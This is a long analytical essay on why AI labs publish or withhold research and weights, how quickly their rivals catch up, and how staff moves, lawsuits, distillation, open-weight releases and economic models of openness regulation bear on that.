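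The fall in the average exaggerates how much developers retreated. The 2025 edition had substantially new questions, including twelve on how a developer obtains its data, and it covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. A change of method had also raised the 2024 average. In 2023, when the average was 37, the researchers used only what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked each company for a report, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 questions. In 2025 some companies sent no report, and the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the 13, including Anthropic.

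Between 2024 and 2025, scores in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* fell by two points for Amazon, five for Anthropic and six for Google, which the new questions might explain. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. Meta and OpenAI had been the most open of the six companies that appear in all three editions, but by 2025 they were the least open. Meta issued no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI.

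Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that openness depends mostly on how much a company prioritizes it, and less on industry-wide pressures. Yet the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses and do not train frontier models. They have less to lose by describing their methods, and their customers may ask for documentation. The scores are consistent with companies disclosing less when close rivals could use what they know, a pattern Arora and colleagues found among American manufacturers. They also fit the simpler explanation that IBM cares more about transparency.

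A developer can lose points on the index for not disclosing its energy use or who uses its products, though neither would help a rival train a model. The index is therefore a poor measure of how much research knowledge a lab withholds, except in its questions on data and computing power, which were among the topics developers disclosed least about.

### What the labs still publish

Google remains one of the most influential publishers in AI. Stanford HAI lists the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, and in 2024 Google contributed to seven of them, tying with Stanford University for the most of any institution. But papers written by companies alone fell from 19 of the 100 in 2022 to six in 2024. Part of the fall could reflect more joint work, because Stanford HAI has a separate category for papers that companies and universities write together. At least one of Google's seven must have had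 authors from outside industry. The rankings for recent years may also change as citations accumulate.

Labs also issue a system card or model card with most new models, describing how they tested the model and what risks they found. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, ran to about 120 pages, mostly on the model's behaviour in safety tests, and described the training data and methods only briefly. Google and other companies promised at an international summit in 2024 to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks. But Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card, and the one it published three weeks later was six pages long, as Fortune (2025) reported.

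Even a long model card may not let outsiders check the results. Wan and colleagues found that companies evaluated their main models extensively but often gave too little detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. If a model was trained on the answers, a high score may reflect memorization more than ability.

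A lab can publish more while keeping its methods secret. In October 2026 OpenAI released some 700 mathematics papers generated by its AI (IBTimes UK, *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research*, 2026). A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how anyone trained the system that found it. The papers advertise OpenAI's model and contribute to mathematics, but they would do little to help Anthropic or Google build a competing one. In a simple count, the papers from that one month would equal a third of everything Ioannidis and his colleagues found for 317 companies over 27 years.

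What the labs publish has changed more clearly than how much they publish. They publish scientific applications, test results and descriptions of risks, but they seldom publish what a competitor would find most useful, which is the architecture of their best models, how they prepared the data and which experiments failed.

Paper counts cannot measure this change. The Transformer paper and a report that leaves out the training method each count as one publication. A count would also reveal an embargo only briefly. If DeepMind delayed every paper by six months, its output would drop for the first six months and then return to the old rate, though every paper would be six months old when it appeared. A paper that a manager rejects, or that a researcher never writes because she expects a rejection, does not appear in a database. To measure withholding, someone would have to compare what a lab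 publishes with what it knows, which only the lab can do.

### Other reasons to publish less

Slow peer review explains part of the decline in formal papers. A journal may take months or years to review a paper, and by then a start-up may have replaced the model described in it. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face says that many AI companies therefore announce their work in blog posts and technical reports, which Ioannidis and his colleagues did not track. But slow review affects where a company publishes more than what it discloses. OpenAI released its GPT-4 report without waiting for a journal and still left out the methods.

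Labs may also be publishing less because they have given their researchers other work. ITdaily reports that DeepMind teams working on Gemini products get more resources than teams doing research. In the year to July 2026, Google reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors, according to a *Financial Times* analysis described in PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. The lab was under pressure to deliver, as Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines by August, Fortune (2026) found. A scientist who moves from protein research to a delayed product will probably write fewer papers even if nobody stops her from publishing. Competition causes this decline too, but by changing what she works on, so she makes no protein discovery for the lab to withhold.

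Lawsuits give developers another reason to keep their training data secret. Authors and publishers have sued several developers over the material they used, and Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A company that lists its sources gives future claimants evidence, so it might keep the list secret even if it had no competitors.

Concern about misuse is harder to separate from competition. OpenAI gave it as a reason for publishing less in 2018, before it had products to protect, so it was probably more than an excuse. But labs also withhold facts that would not help anyone build a weapon or break into a network, such as the length of a training run, and concern about misuse alone does not explain that. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI also warned that a race between developers could lower safety standards. A lab that fears such a race has a reason to keep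 any efficient training method secret, whether or not a criminal could use it. An outsider cannot tell this motive from a wish to stay ahead, because both lead the lab to withhold the same things.

Of all the details the labs omit, model size is the best evidence that they withhold information because of competition. Stating the number of parameters would take no staff time, need no peer review, and wouldn't help anyone suing over copyright. But it would help a rival estimate what the model costs to run and how much profit its owner makes on each sale. Competition also explains DeepMind's six-month embargo better than concern about misuse does. A dangerous method would still be dangerous after six months, but by then Google might no longer need its head start.

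## Why do developers give some models away and keep others closed?

Developers that will not disclose the size of their best model sometimes let anyone download a different one. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone may use commercially, but kept its flagship models closed. Meta gave away its Llama models for years, kept their successor closed in April 2026, and released an open model again in October.

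An open release attracts users, earns goodwill and lets outsiders improve the model at their own expense. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) reports that outsiders had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models by August 2026. But openness can also help customers move to a rival. LlamaFactory, a free tool, can further train more than 100 models, so a company that has set it up for one model can reuse much of that work with the next.

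The developer of a closed model can benefit when customers find it hard to switch. Over months of use, a customer learns which instructions produce poor answers and builds tests and software around the model's behavior. Much of that work may be useless with another company's model.

A model's weights alone do not show how its developer trained it, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek has published engineering details as well as weights. One of its methods, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory a model needs by storing a compressed record of the text it has already processed.

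### Giving away one product to sell another

A company that sells one of two products that people use together gains when the other becomes cheaper. Economists call such products complements. Suppose a business will pay up to $100 a month for an AI service that requires both a model and computers to run it on. If the model costs $60, a cloud company can charge at most $40 for the computers. If an equally good model is free, the cloud company can charge more, up to $100 if it has no competitors.

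The blog essay *If Research Is Truly Useful, Why Not Keep It Secret?* (2026) explains several releases by how each company makes money. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on and gives away Dynamo, its software for running them. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it loses little revenue by giving models away, and its free models put pressure on the prices of companies that sell access to theirs. Anthropic keeps Claude closed but gave away the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to other software, which makes Claude more useful to businesses.

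These are the essay's interpretations, not the companies' own accounts. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a related but different reason, arguing that open models would keep companies from depending on a single supplier. Still, some of the strongest supporters of open weights do sell complements. In July 2026 Microsoft hosted a public letter supporting open weights, whose signatories included cloud and hardware companies.

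Alibaba has released the weights of many Qwen models and sells a complement, the cloud computing to run them. But other cloud companies can run the same weights, so Alibaba may pay for the training while a competitor earns the hosting fees.

Some developers attach conditions to the weights they release. Under the licence for Meta's October 2026 model, a company with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement to use the model in its products (Lambert, 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*). Other developers of open models use similar terms to get a share of what hosting companies earn.

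### A customer who can leave

Xu and colleagues analysed the choice between open and closed as a game played over two periods. It has three companies: an established developer, a newcomer that will offer a competing model, and a customer that builds an application, such as a coding assistant, on one of the two. The game goes as follows:

1. The established developer chooses a high or low fee per unit of use. It also chooses how open to be, which covers documentation, tools and the right to modify the model as well as weights.
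2. The customer decides how much effort to put into adapting the model to its application. More effort makes the application better, so people use it more.
3. In the second period the newcomer arrives with an equally capable model at the low fee. The customer chooses between the two models and adapts the one it has chosen.

Labour can be most of the cost of adapting a model. Xu and colleagues cite a project that trained a small Llama model to choose headlines. The project spent about $3 on computing, but the researchers rated the engineering effort as high.

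In the game, openness in the first period makes the established developer's model cheaper to adapt immediately. It also makes the newcomer's model cheaper to adapt later through a public spillover, because the customer can reuse public tools and documentation. Using the established model also gives the customer experience that makes that model cheaper to adapt next time, but in the basic version of the game, none of this experience helps with the newcomer's model.

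The customer stays with the established developer if

*kQ*₁ ≥ *γη*₁

Here *Q*₁ is the customer's effort in the first period, which in this game equals the amount of use. The strength of learning, *k*, is how much each unit of use helps the customer adapt the same model later. The developer's openness in the first period is *η*₁, and *γ*, which the basic version sets to 1, is how much that openness helps with the newcomer's model. The left side is the advantage of staying, and the right side is the advantage of leaving.

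The condition applies when both developers charge the low fee in the second period and are equally open. In the game, both choose full openness in that period because there is no third period in which openness could lose them a customer.

In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the customer earns 5 for each unit of use, the high fee is 2.5 and the low fee is 0.5. Openness, *η*₁, runs from 0 to 1.5, and full openness cuts the cost of a given amount of adaptation by 60 percent. The customer's most profitable effort is 1.25 × (1 + *η*₁) at the high fee and 2.25 × (1 + *η*₁) at the low one.

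Suppose *k* is 0.12 and the developer charges the high fee with openness of 0.4. The customer's effort is 1.75, so *kQ*₁ is 0.21. If *γ* is 1, the right side is 0.4 and the customer leaves. If *γ* is 0.5, perhaps because the newcomer's model works with fewer of the public tools, the right side is 0.2 and the customer stays. Charging the low fee would increase effort to 3.15 and *kQ*₁ to 0.378, which is almost enough to keep the customer even when *γ* is 1.

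### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

The developer has three strategies worth considering. Under Harvest, it charges the high fee, opens the model fully and lets the customer leave after the first period. Under Defend, it charges the high fee but restricts openness just enough to keep the customer. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee, so the customer uses the model more and gains more experience with it. The developer can then be more open without losing the customer.

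The table uses the same example, with *γ* equal to 1, and shows the developer's total profit over both periods.

| Strength of learning (*k*) | Profit from Harvest | Profit from Defend | Profit from Dominate | Openness under the most profitable strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | 1.29 |

When learning is weak, the developer can keep the customer only by revealing almost nothing, which would reduce use and revenue in the first period. It does better by opening fully and collecting the high fee while it can. Once *k* passes 0.192, the second period's revenue is worth protecting, so the developer switches to Defend and cuts openness from 1.5 to about 0.32. As learning strengthens further, the customer would lose more by leaving, so the developer can be slightly more open.

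When *k* reaches 0.237, a price cut becomes worthwhile. The lower fee increases use, which adds enough experience that the developer can raise openness from 0.42 to 1.14 and still keep the customer. Openness therefore falls and then rises as learning strengthens, though this full sequence does not occur for every set of fees and costs.

Nobody has measured *k* for a real application. Xu and colleagues propose giving similar teams different amounts of practice with one model, then setting them new tasks on that model and on a competitor's. The cost savings would show how much experience the teams had gained and how much of it transferred to the competitor's model. There is only limited evidence so far that experience makes customers less likely to switch models. In a survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, some reported that their work on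 prompts and automated workflows had made switching more costly.

### When compulsory openness does harm

A law requiring full openness would not change what a developer that would have chosen Harvest does. It would force one that would have chosen Defend to open up, and the customer would gain in both periods. But under Dominate, the developer charges little in the first period because it expects to keep the customer. With full openness, it could no longer expect this, so it would charge more. Xu and colleagues call the result an openness trap if the harm from the higher fee outweighs the benefit of easier adaptation.

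In the example with *k* at 0.26, the law raises openness only from 1.41 to 1.5, but the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5. Use falls from 5.42 to 3.13 in the first period, then rises from 13.55 to 14.06 in the second because the newcomer's model has become cheaper to adapt. Total welfare, the sum of all the companies' profits and the benefit to end users, falls from about 159 to 154.

The trap is small in this example. It occurs only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the upper limit of the cases Xu and colleagues study, and it never reduces welfare by more than about 9 percent. When *k* is 0.2, where the developer would otherwise choose Defend, the same law nearly triples welfare, from 56 to 154.

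Small changes to the assumptions remove the trap. With these fees and costs, it disappears if *γ* is two thirds or less. The developer may still restrict openness when *γ* is between two ninths and two thirds, but forcing it to open up never lowers welfare. The trap also disappears if a little of the customer's experience carries over to the newcomer's model. The coefficient for transferable experience only has to exceed about 0.005, while the one for experience with the original model can be as high as 0.267.

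In another version of the game, the newcomer must pay to enter the market. If that cost is moderate, the established developer can limit its openness enough to make entry unprofitable, then charge the high fee in both periods. Requiring openness lets the newcomer in, and in Xu and colleagues' example it raises welfare even after subtracting the cost of entry.

These gains are not a good estimate of what a real law would achieve, because the game starts with a finished model and leaves out the cost of developing it. A company that expected to give up its advantage might spend less on training the next model, and the resulting loss could be much larger than anything in the example.

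### Why a penalty may not open the strongest models

A developer may also decide to break an openness rule and pay the penalty. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study this possibility in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, using a game with one developer and one specialist company that improves the developer's model for a particular purpose. A regulator decides how open a model must be to count as open source and sets a penalty for models that fall short. The two companies then bargain over how to divide the revenue, the developer chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist chooses how much to improve it.

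Opening a model makes it cheaper for a specialist to improve and earns the developer some reputation, but it reduces what the developer can charge for access. Partly opening a weak model can be profitable because the model needs the specialist's improvements to attract customers. If the model is strong, the developer keeps it closed because it already sells well.

Suppose a strong model earns its developer 100 in revenue when closed and costs 1 to run, for a profit of 99. Full openness would bring a reputational benefit worth 10, but the regulator requires the model to be only half open. The developer would then earn 50 in direct revenue and 5 in reputation, and spend 0.5 on running the model and 50 on preparing the release, leaving 4.5. It would comply only if the penalty for refusing exceeded 94.5, the difference between the two profits.

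The 50 for preparing the release comes from Qiu and colleagues' assumption that the cost of documenting a model and managing its risks rises in step with its performance. Even if preparation were free, the developer would have only 54.5 at half openness, compared with 99 if it stayed closed, so it would still take a penalty of 44.5 to change its decision.

Regulation works better for weak models in this game. A moderate requirement can make both the developer and the specialist better off by leading to a partly open model that the developer would not have chosen alone. For stronger models, an effective rule mostly moves money from the developer to the specialist. If the requirement is too strict for the size of the penalty, the developer keeps its model closed and pays the penalty, and both companies lose. If both the requirement and the penalty are too high, the developer withdraws the model.

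The European Union's AI Act rewards openness by exempting open-source models from some of its disclosure and documentation rules. But Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out that the exemption does not cover frontier models. It therefore doesn't benefit the developers who have the most to lose by opening a model.

Requiring openness can backfire in both games. In Xu and colleagues' game, the developer obeys the rule but raises its price because it can no longer retain its customer. In Qiu and colleagues' game, the developer has no competitor and may pay the penalty instead of complying. In both games a developer has only one model, although real companies often keep one model closed and give another away.

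Neither game includes research that one lab passes directly to another. In Xu and colleagues' analysis, openness helps a customer use the newcomer's model but does not help the newcomer train a better one. In the example of the two labs with one discovery each, the reason for withholding was that sharing would directly help a competitor. Both games also leave out the harm a model might do. Qiu and colleagues count the expense of managing an open model's risks, but nobody in their game suffers from its misuse.

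### What the companies did

Meta's history fits the idea of complements fairly well at first. It could give Llama away because it made its money from advertising. In April 2026 it offered Muse Spark through its own apps and an API (which lets other companies' software use the model) but did not release the weights. Meta now had model access to sell, and free copies could have undercut those sales. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* announced an upgrade in July, and in September the company released version 1.3 without saying whether it would ever release the weights.

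On 15 October, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) describes this as a change of direction. Meta wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that "we want everyone to have access to the best models." But a few days earlier it had introduced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as reasons.

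Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is probably version 1.2 with extra safety training. If so, Meta gave away a model it had already replaced twice. He ranks Muse Wonder close to the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Muse Spark Open behind the best free Chinese models. Meta kept the stronger model closed and gave away the weaker one, as one would expect from Qiu and colleagues' analysis. OpenAI similarly gives away gpt-oss but not its flagship models, and Google gives away small models called Gemma but keeps Gemini closed.

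The economics of complements alone cannot explain why Meta held back Muse Wonder. If free models help Meta's advertising business and weaken its competitors, a better free model should do more of both. Meta may have wanted to sell access to its strongest model, or it may have worried about misuse, as the mention of security suggests.

Moonshot AI fits this pattern less easily. It released the full weights of Kimi K3, its flagship at the time, which independent tests in July placed near strong closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. One explanation is that developers care more about how much better their model is than the alternatives than about how good it is. Moonshot was still behind the leaders and needed customers to notice it. Qiu and colleagues cannot test this explanation because their game has no competing developers.

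In November 2026 Alibaba also closed its flagship model, Qwen4-Max. Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that earlier Qwen flagships had open weights. Alibaba said the new model's coding scores were near the top, but on one of the published tests it scored 48.5, well below Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Kimi K3.1 at 67.2. The model's strength alone therefore doesn't explain the change well.

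Alibaba's closing of its flagship model looks like the strategy called Defend, in which a developer reveals less to keep its customers. The price does not obviously match, because Xu and colleagues pair a low fee with greater openness, and Alibaba charges only $1.50 for each million tokens (word fragments) a customer sends to the model. But a price low by American standards may be high for Alibaba's customers, who can choose among several free Chinese models. Without evidence on what those customers have learned and could take elsewhere, the theory can fit almost any combination of price and openness.

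DeepSeek comes closer than any of these companies to giving research knowledge to its competitors. It has also benefited from such sharing, since it built one of its free models on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Customers who had adapted the Qwen model could keep the same training software when they moved to DeepSeek's, so Alibaba had helped a competitor both make a model and win customers for it.

The blog essay suggests that Chinese developers publish to gain influence and to attract programmers to their cheap paid services. That is plausible for companies trying to catch up, but it explains why they give away weights better than why they publish engineering details. Most customers only need to know that a model works and what it costs to run. The details are useful mainly to people who train models, so DeepSeek may publish them to impress researchers it wants to hire.

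### Do open releases make closed labs publish more?

A closed lab can read DeepSeek's papers, adopt its methods and publish nothing in return. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open allows companies to use the model for internal research without a separate agreement, so OpenAI or Anthropic could examine the weights and learn from the architecture without having to give Meta anything in return.

It is hard to know how often closed labs use methods that open labs publish, because a closed lab that started using DeepSeek's memory-saving method would have no reason to announce it. There is better evidence that openness has not led other labs to share much in return. In January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model and a paper on how it had trained it. Three months later, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. DeepMind had probably planned those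 rules before R1 appeared, so the release may not have caused them, but it did not prevent them either.

Open releases could also make closed labs more willing to publish methods that no longer give them an advantage. In the two-lab example, if B could already download a method as good as A's, A would lose nothing by sharing its own and might gain some goodwill.

Muse Spark Open is the best example of this effect. Lambert estimates that, without it and a new model from the American start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Meta's competitors could already download stronger models than the one it released, so the weights gave them little new. The same explanation fits gpt-oss, which was released seven months after R1. But neither release shows that a closed lab has become more willing to explain how it trains its best model.

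*If Research Is Truly Useful, Why Not Keep It Secret?* argues more broadly that labs gain little by hiding new methods, because rivals will rediscover or reverse-engineer most of them within weeks or months. It adds that secrecy drives researchers away. According to the essay, Yann LeCun, a leading AI scientist, left Meta in late 2025 partly because he felt that its research laboratory had less freedom to publish. He then founded a competing company that raised $1.03 billion in its first round of funding. LeCun may well have had other reasons to leave Meta.

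The essay gives no data on how quickly methods spread, and DeepMind's embargo suggests that Google considers even six months of secrecy worthwhile. Developers replace models every few months, so a short delay may cover most of the time in which a method gives its owner an advantage.

Free models may make closed labs more secretive about their newest work. A business that can do most of its work with a free model will pay for a closed one only where the closed one is clearly better. The methods that make it better then bring in most of the lab's revenue, so the lab has more reason to guard them. It might readily publish what DeepSeek has already explained and say less than before about everything else.

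## How long can a lab keep a discovery from its rivals?

Google DeepMind holds back its most sensitive papers for six months. A delay of that length makes most sense if rivals would otherwise take months to learn the same things, rather than weeks or years. How long a secret lasts depends on the kind of knowledge and how it gets out. Staff take it to new employers or mention it to friends, and products reveal part of it. Rivals may also discover it independently or train on answers from the lab's model.

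### Staff who change employer

Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Three in five therefore took what they knew to one of these three direct competitors. Others, including David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, started new competitors.

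Staff move unevenly between labs. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people in these roles for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 in the summer of 2026. Growth explains part of the difference, since Anthropic has more than doubled its technical staff every year, and a company growing that fast hires far more people than it loses. But moves between pairs of labs also favor Anthropic. The venture-capital firm SignalFire estimated that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic probably learns more from its rivals' former staff than its rivals learn from former Anthropic staff.

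Secrecy may itself lead staff to leave. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that DeepMind's position worsened at about the time it tightened its publication rules. Staff also mentioned cash offers, low morale and the chance of shares in companies about to go public, so the rules may have mattered little. If they did matter, keeping a paper from Anthropic may have led its author to move there.

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters, has refused since 1872 to enforce most contracts that bar an employee from joining a competitor. Employers have more power elsewhere. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind held some British staff to paid six-month bans on joining a competitor, and some senior researchers to a year. Long notice periods have a similar effect, because the employer can send the person home on full pay until the period ends. Chinese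 law allows bans of up to two years if the employer pays compensation. After a year away, a researcher keeps most of her skill, but her knowledge of particular methods is several models out of date.

Employees everywhere risk a lawsuit if they take code or documents when they leave. Elon Musk's xAI sued a former researcher, Xuechen Li, in August 2025, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about Grok to bring to OpenAI. It sued OpenAI the next month. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026 and again on 15 June, the second time without allowing xAI to amend its complaint. She reasoned that asking a new hire about past work is a routine part of recruitment and does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). xAI has appealed, arguing in its opening brief that Lin set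 an impossibly high standard, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (24 August 2026).

A company whose suit survives that stage must still show that the new employer used the secret. Mondaq notes that possessing it is not enough under California case law, and federal courts there want specific facts instead of an inference from which employees moved to which company. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* expects proof of use to be one of the hardest questions in such cases, as it is for patents on training methods. Apple, which is pressing similar claims against OpenAI, said in August 2026 that it had reason to believe at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its confidential information, Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports. Such suits may deter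 people from copying files, but they do little to protect what people remember.

### Talk, and guesses from a finished product

Nobody has measured how much research knowledge passes between labs in conversation, but some secrets are certainly small enough to pass that way. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 that some algorithmic secrets worth $100 million are a few lines of code. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets and that staff chattered at parties in San Francisco. He was arguing for tighter security, so he had a reason to stress the leaks. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had since limited which employees may know about a given project.

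A researcher chatting at a party may reveal which of ten ideas worked, though they seldom explain the full method. The listener then doesn't need to test the other nine.

A new product can show the whole industry at once that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because other labs put real effort into a problem after one lab has shown it can be solved. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers), and did not explain how it had trained it. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computation to train as o1, though its figure for o1 is largely a guess. A small academic team with fewer resources and little public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2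 within seven months of its release.

Even a rival that learned the method on the day of release would need time to use it. Epoch AI assumes a training run of three months, during which the leader moves further ahead. The rival also has to find out what works with its own data and chips. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not spared them that work.

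### Two refutations in one month

Sometimes a rival makes the same discovery without a leak. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem that asks whether each variable in a list can be set to true or false so that many short conditions are all satisfied. According to the hypothesis, the time any method needs to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables.

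*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) dates the Anthropic model's discovery of the core algorithm to 16 October. OpenAI released its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The ten-day gap is between Anthropic's discovery and OpenAI's publication, so the two discoveries may have been closer together or further apart. Either way, neither lab would have gained much by withholding its result.

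A training method could stay secret for much longer than a mathematical result, which is unusually easy to rediscover. In this case, theorists had stated the hypothesis about 25 years earlier, so both labs knew exactly what to look for, and a computer could check the proof. A lab looking for better training methods doesn't know which ones its rivals have found, and testing a candidate may occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

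Outsiders also heard about both refutations only because the labs wanted credit for them. Two labs that find the same training method have little reason to announce it, and if only one finds it, outsiders do not learn that the other failed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the public record how often labs rediscover each other's work. Rediscovery may become more common as labs hand research to AI systems that have read the same literature and may try the same ideas first.

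### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation copies some of what a model can do without revealing how its developer built it. The result depends partly on how many answers a company obtains from the stronger model and how much computing power it has to train its own, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its director, Meserole, accepts in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) that distillation has many legitimate uses. Developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The dispute is over companies that distill someone else's model on a large scale and against the owner's terms.

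Distillation works well within limits. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models. In Epoch AI's comparison, R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics contest, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach nearly the same general ability with several times less computing power. That would not make up for the roughly tenfold shortage many Chinese developers face. Strong reasoning usually also requires large-scale training by trial and error, which distillation does not replace.

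Early in 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each published evidence of what they regarded as industrial-scale distillation by Chinese developers. Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, later said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to make Kimi K3. The Next Web reported that three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, on 8 September. The American labs have not responded jointly, partly because they fear antitrust law.

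In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, 2026). They are right that it is standard, and it is not in itself illegal, but their defense does not address the complaint that companies disguised who they were and broke terms they had agreed to.

People also disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, calls it a major driver. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side can easily prove its case. An American lab may be able to tell from its records that someone collected its model's answers, but not how much those answers improved a Chinese model. A Chinese developer could train one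 version with the answers and one without, but it has no reason to publish the comparison. Chinese developers have also made their own discoveries, such as DeepSeek's way of saving memory.

Some apparent copying happened too fast for distillation to explain. Z.ai released GLM-5 on 11 February 2026, six days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and people on social media called it a cut-price Opus. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* stresses that nobody has suggested GLM-5 borrowed from Opus. The two models were also less alike than the comments implied, with GLM-5 scoring 147 and Opus 4.6 scoring 155 on an index Epoch AI compiles from many tests.

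Distillation may also make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on the tests their developers targeted but worse in general. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Distillation could cause this difference, but so could tuning a model to public tests without copying anyone.

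### How large the leads are

A lab's lead is the time a follower needs to match what the lab can already do. Just Security reports that Chris Meserole testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped to cut this to between 4 and 6 months. The main text of his written testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026 does not give these figures or a method for reaching them. His organisation's members include the labs that made the accusations about distillation.

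*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures the lead of closed models over open-weight ones in cybersecurity. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks, then looked for the earlier closed model that had done about as well as the open-weight one. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, matched a closed model from February on the short tasks, but only one from the previous November on the simulated networks. AISI did not test Kimi K3, whose weights were not yet public. It also warns that the result does not predict whether open models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April.

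Epoch AI has tracked the lead for longer and across more subjects. The table shows its figures, from *Open-weight models*, alongside the others.

| Source | Comparison | Latest lead | Earlier lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meserole, 2026 | American over foreign models | 4 to 6 months | 12 to 18 months, undated |
| AISI, July 2026 | Closed over open-weight, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 |
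| Epoch AI, 16 October 2026 | Closed over open-weight, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | none given |
| Epoch AI, 29 May 2026 | Closed over open-weight, many subjects | 4 months on average | about 3 months in October 2025 |

The estimates agree more on the size of the lead than on whether it is growing or shrinking. Meserole and AISI describe a shrinking lead, but on Epoch AI's general measure it grew slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. Epoch's cybersecurity figure for October is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two used different tests, so this does not show that the gap has widened. Other official assessments rate the followers lower. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* cites a British government assessment that the leading Chinese open-weight models are about eight months behind. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cybersecurity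 than the strongest closed American models.

None of these figures measures how long a method stays secret. A rival may match a model without learning how its developer made it, or may know the method but lack the chips to use it. The estimates also start from a model's release, and the lab may have used a new method internally for months before that.

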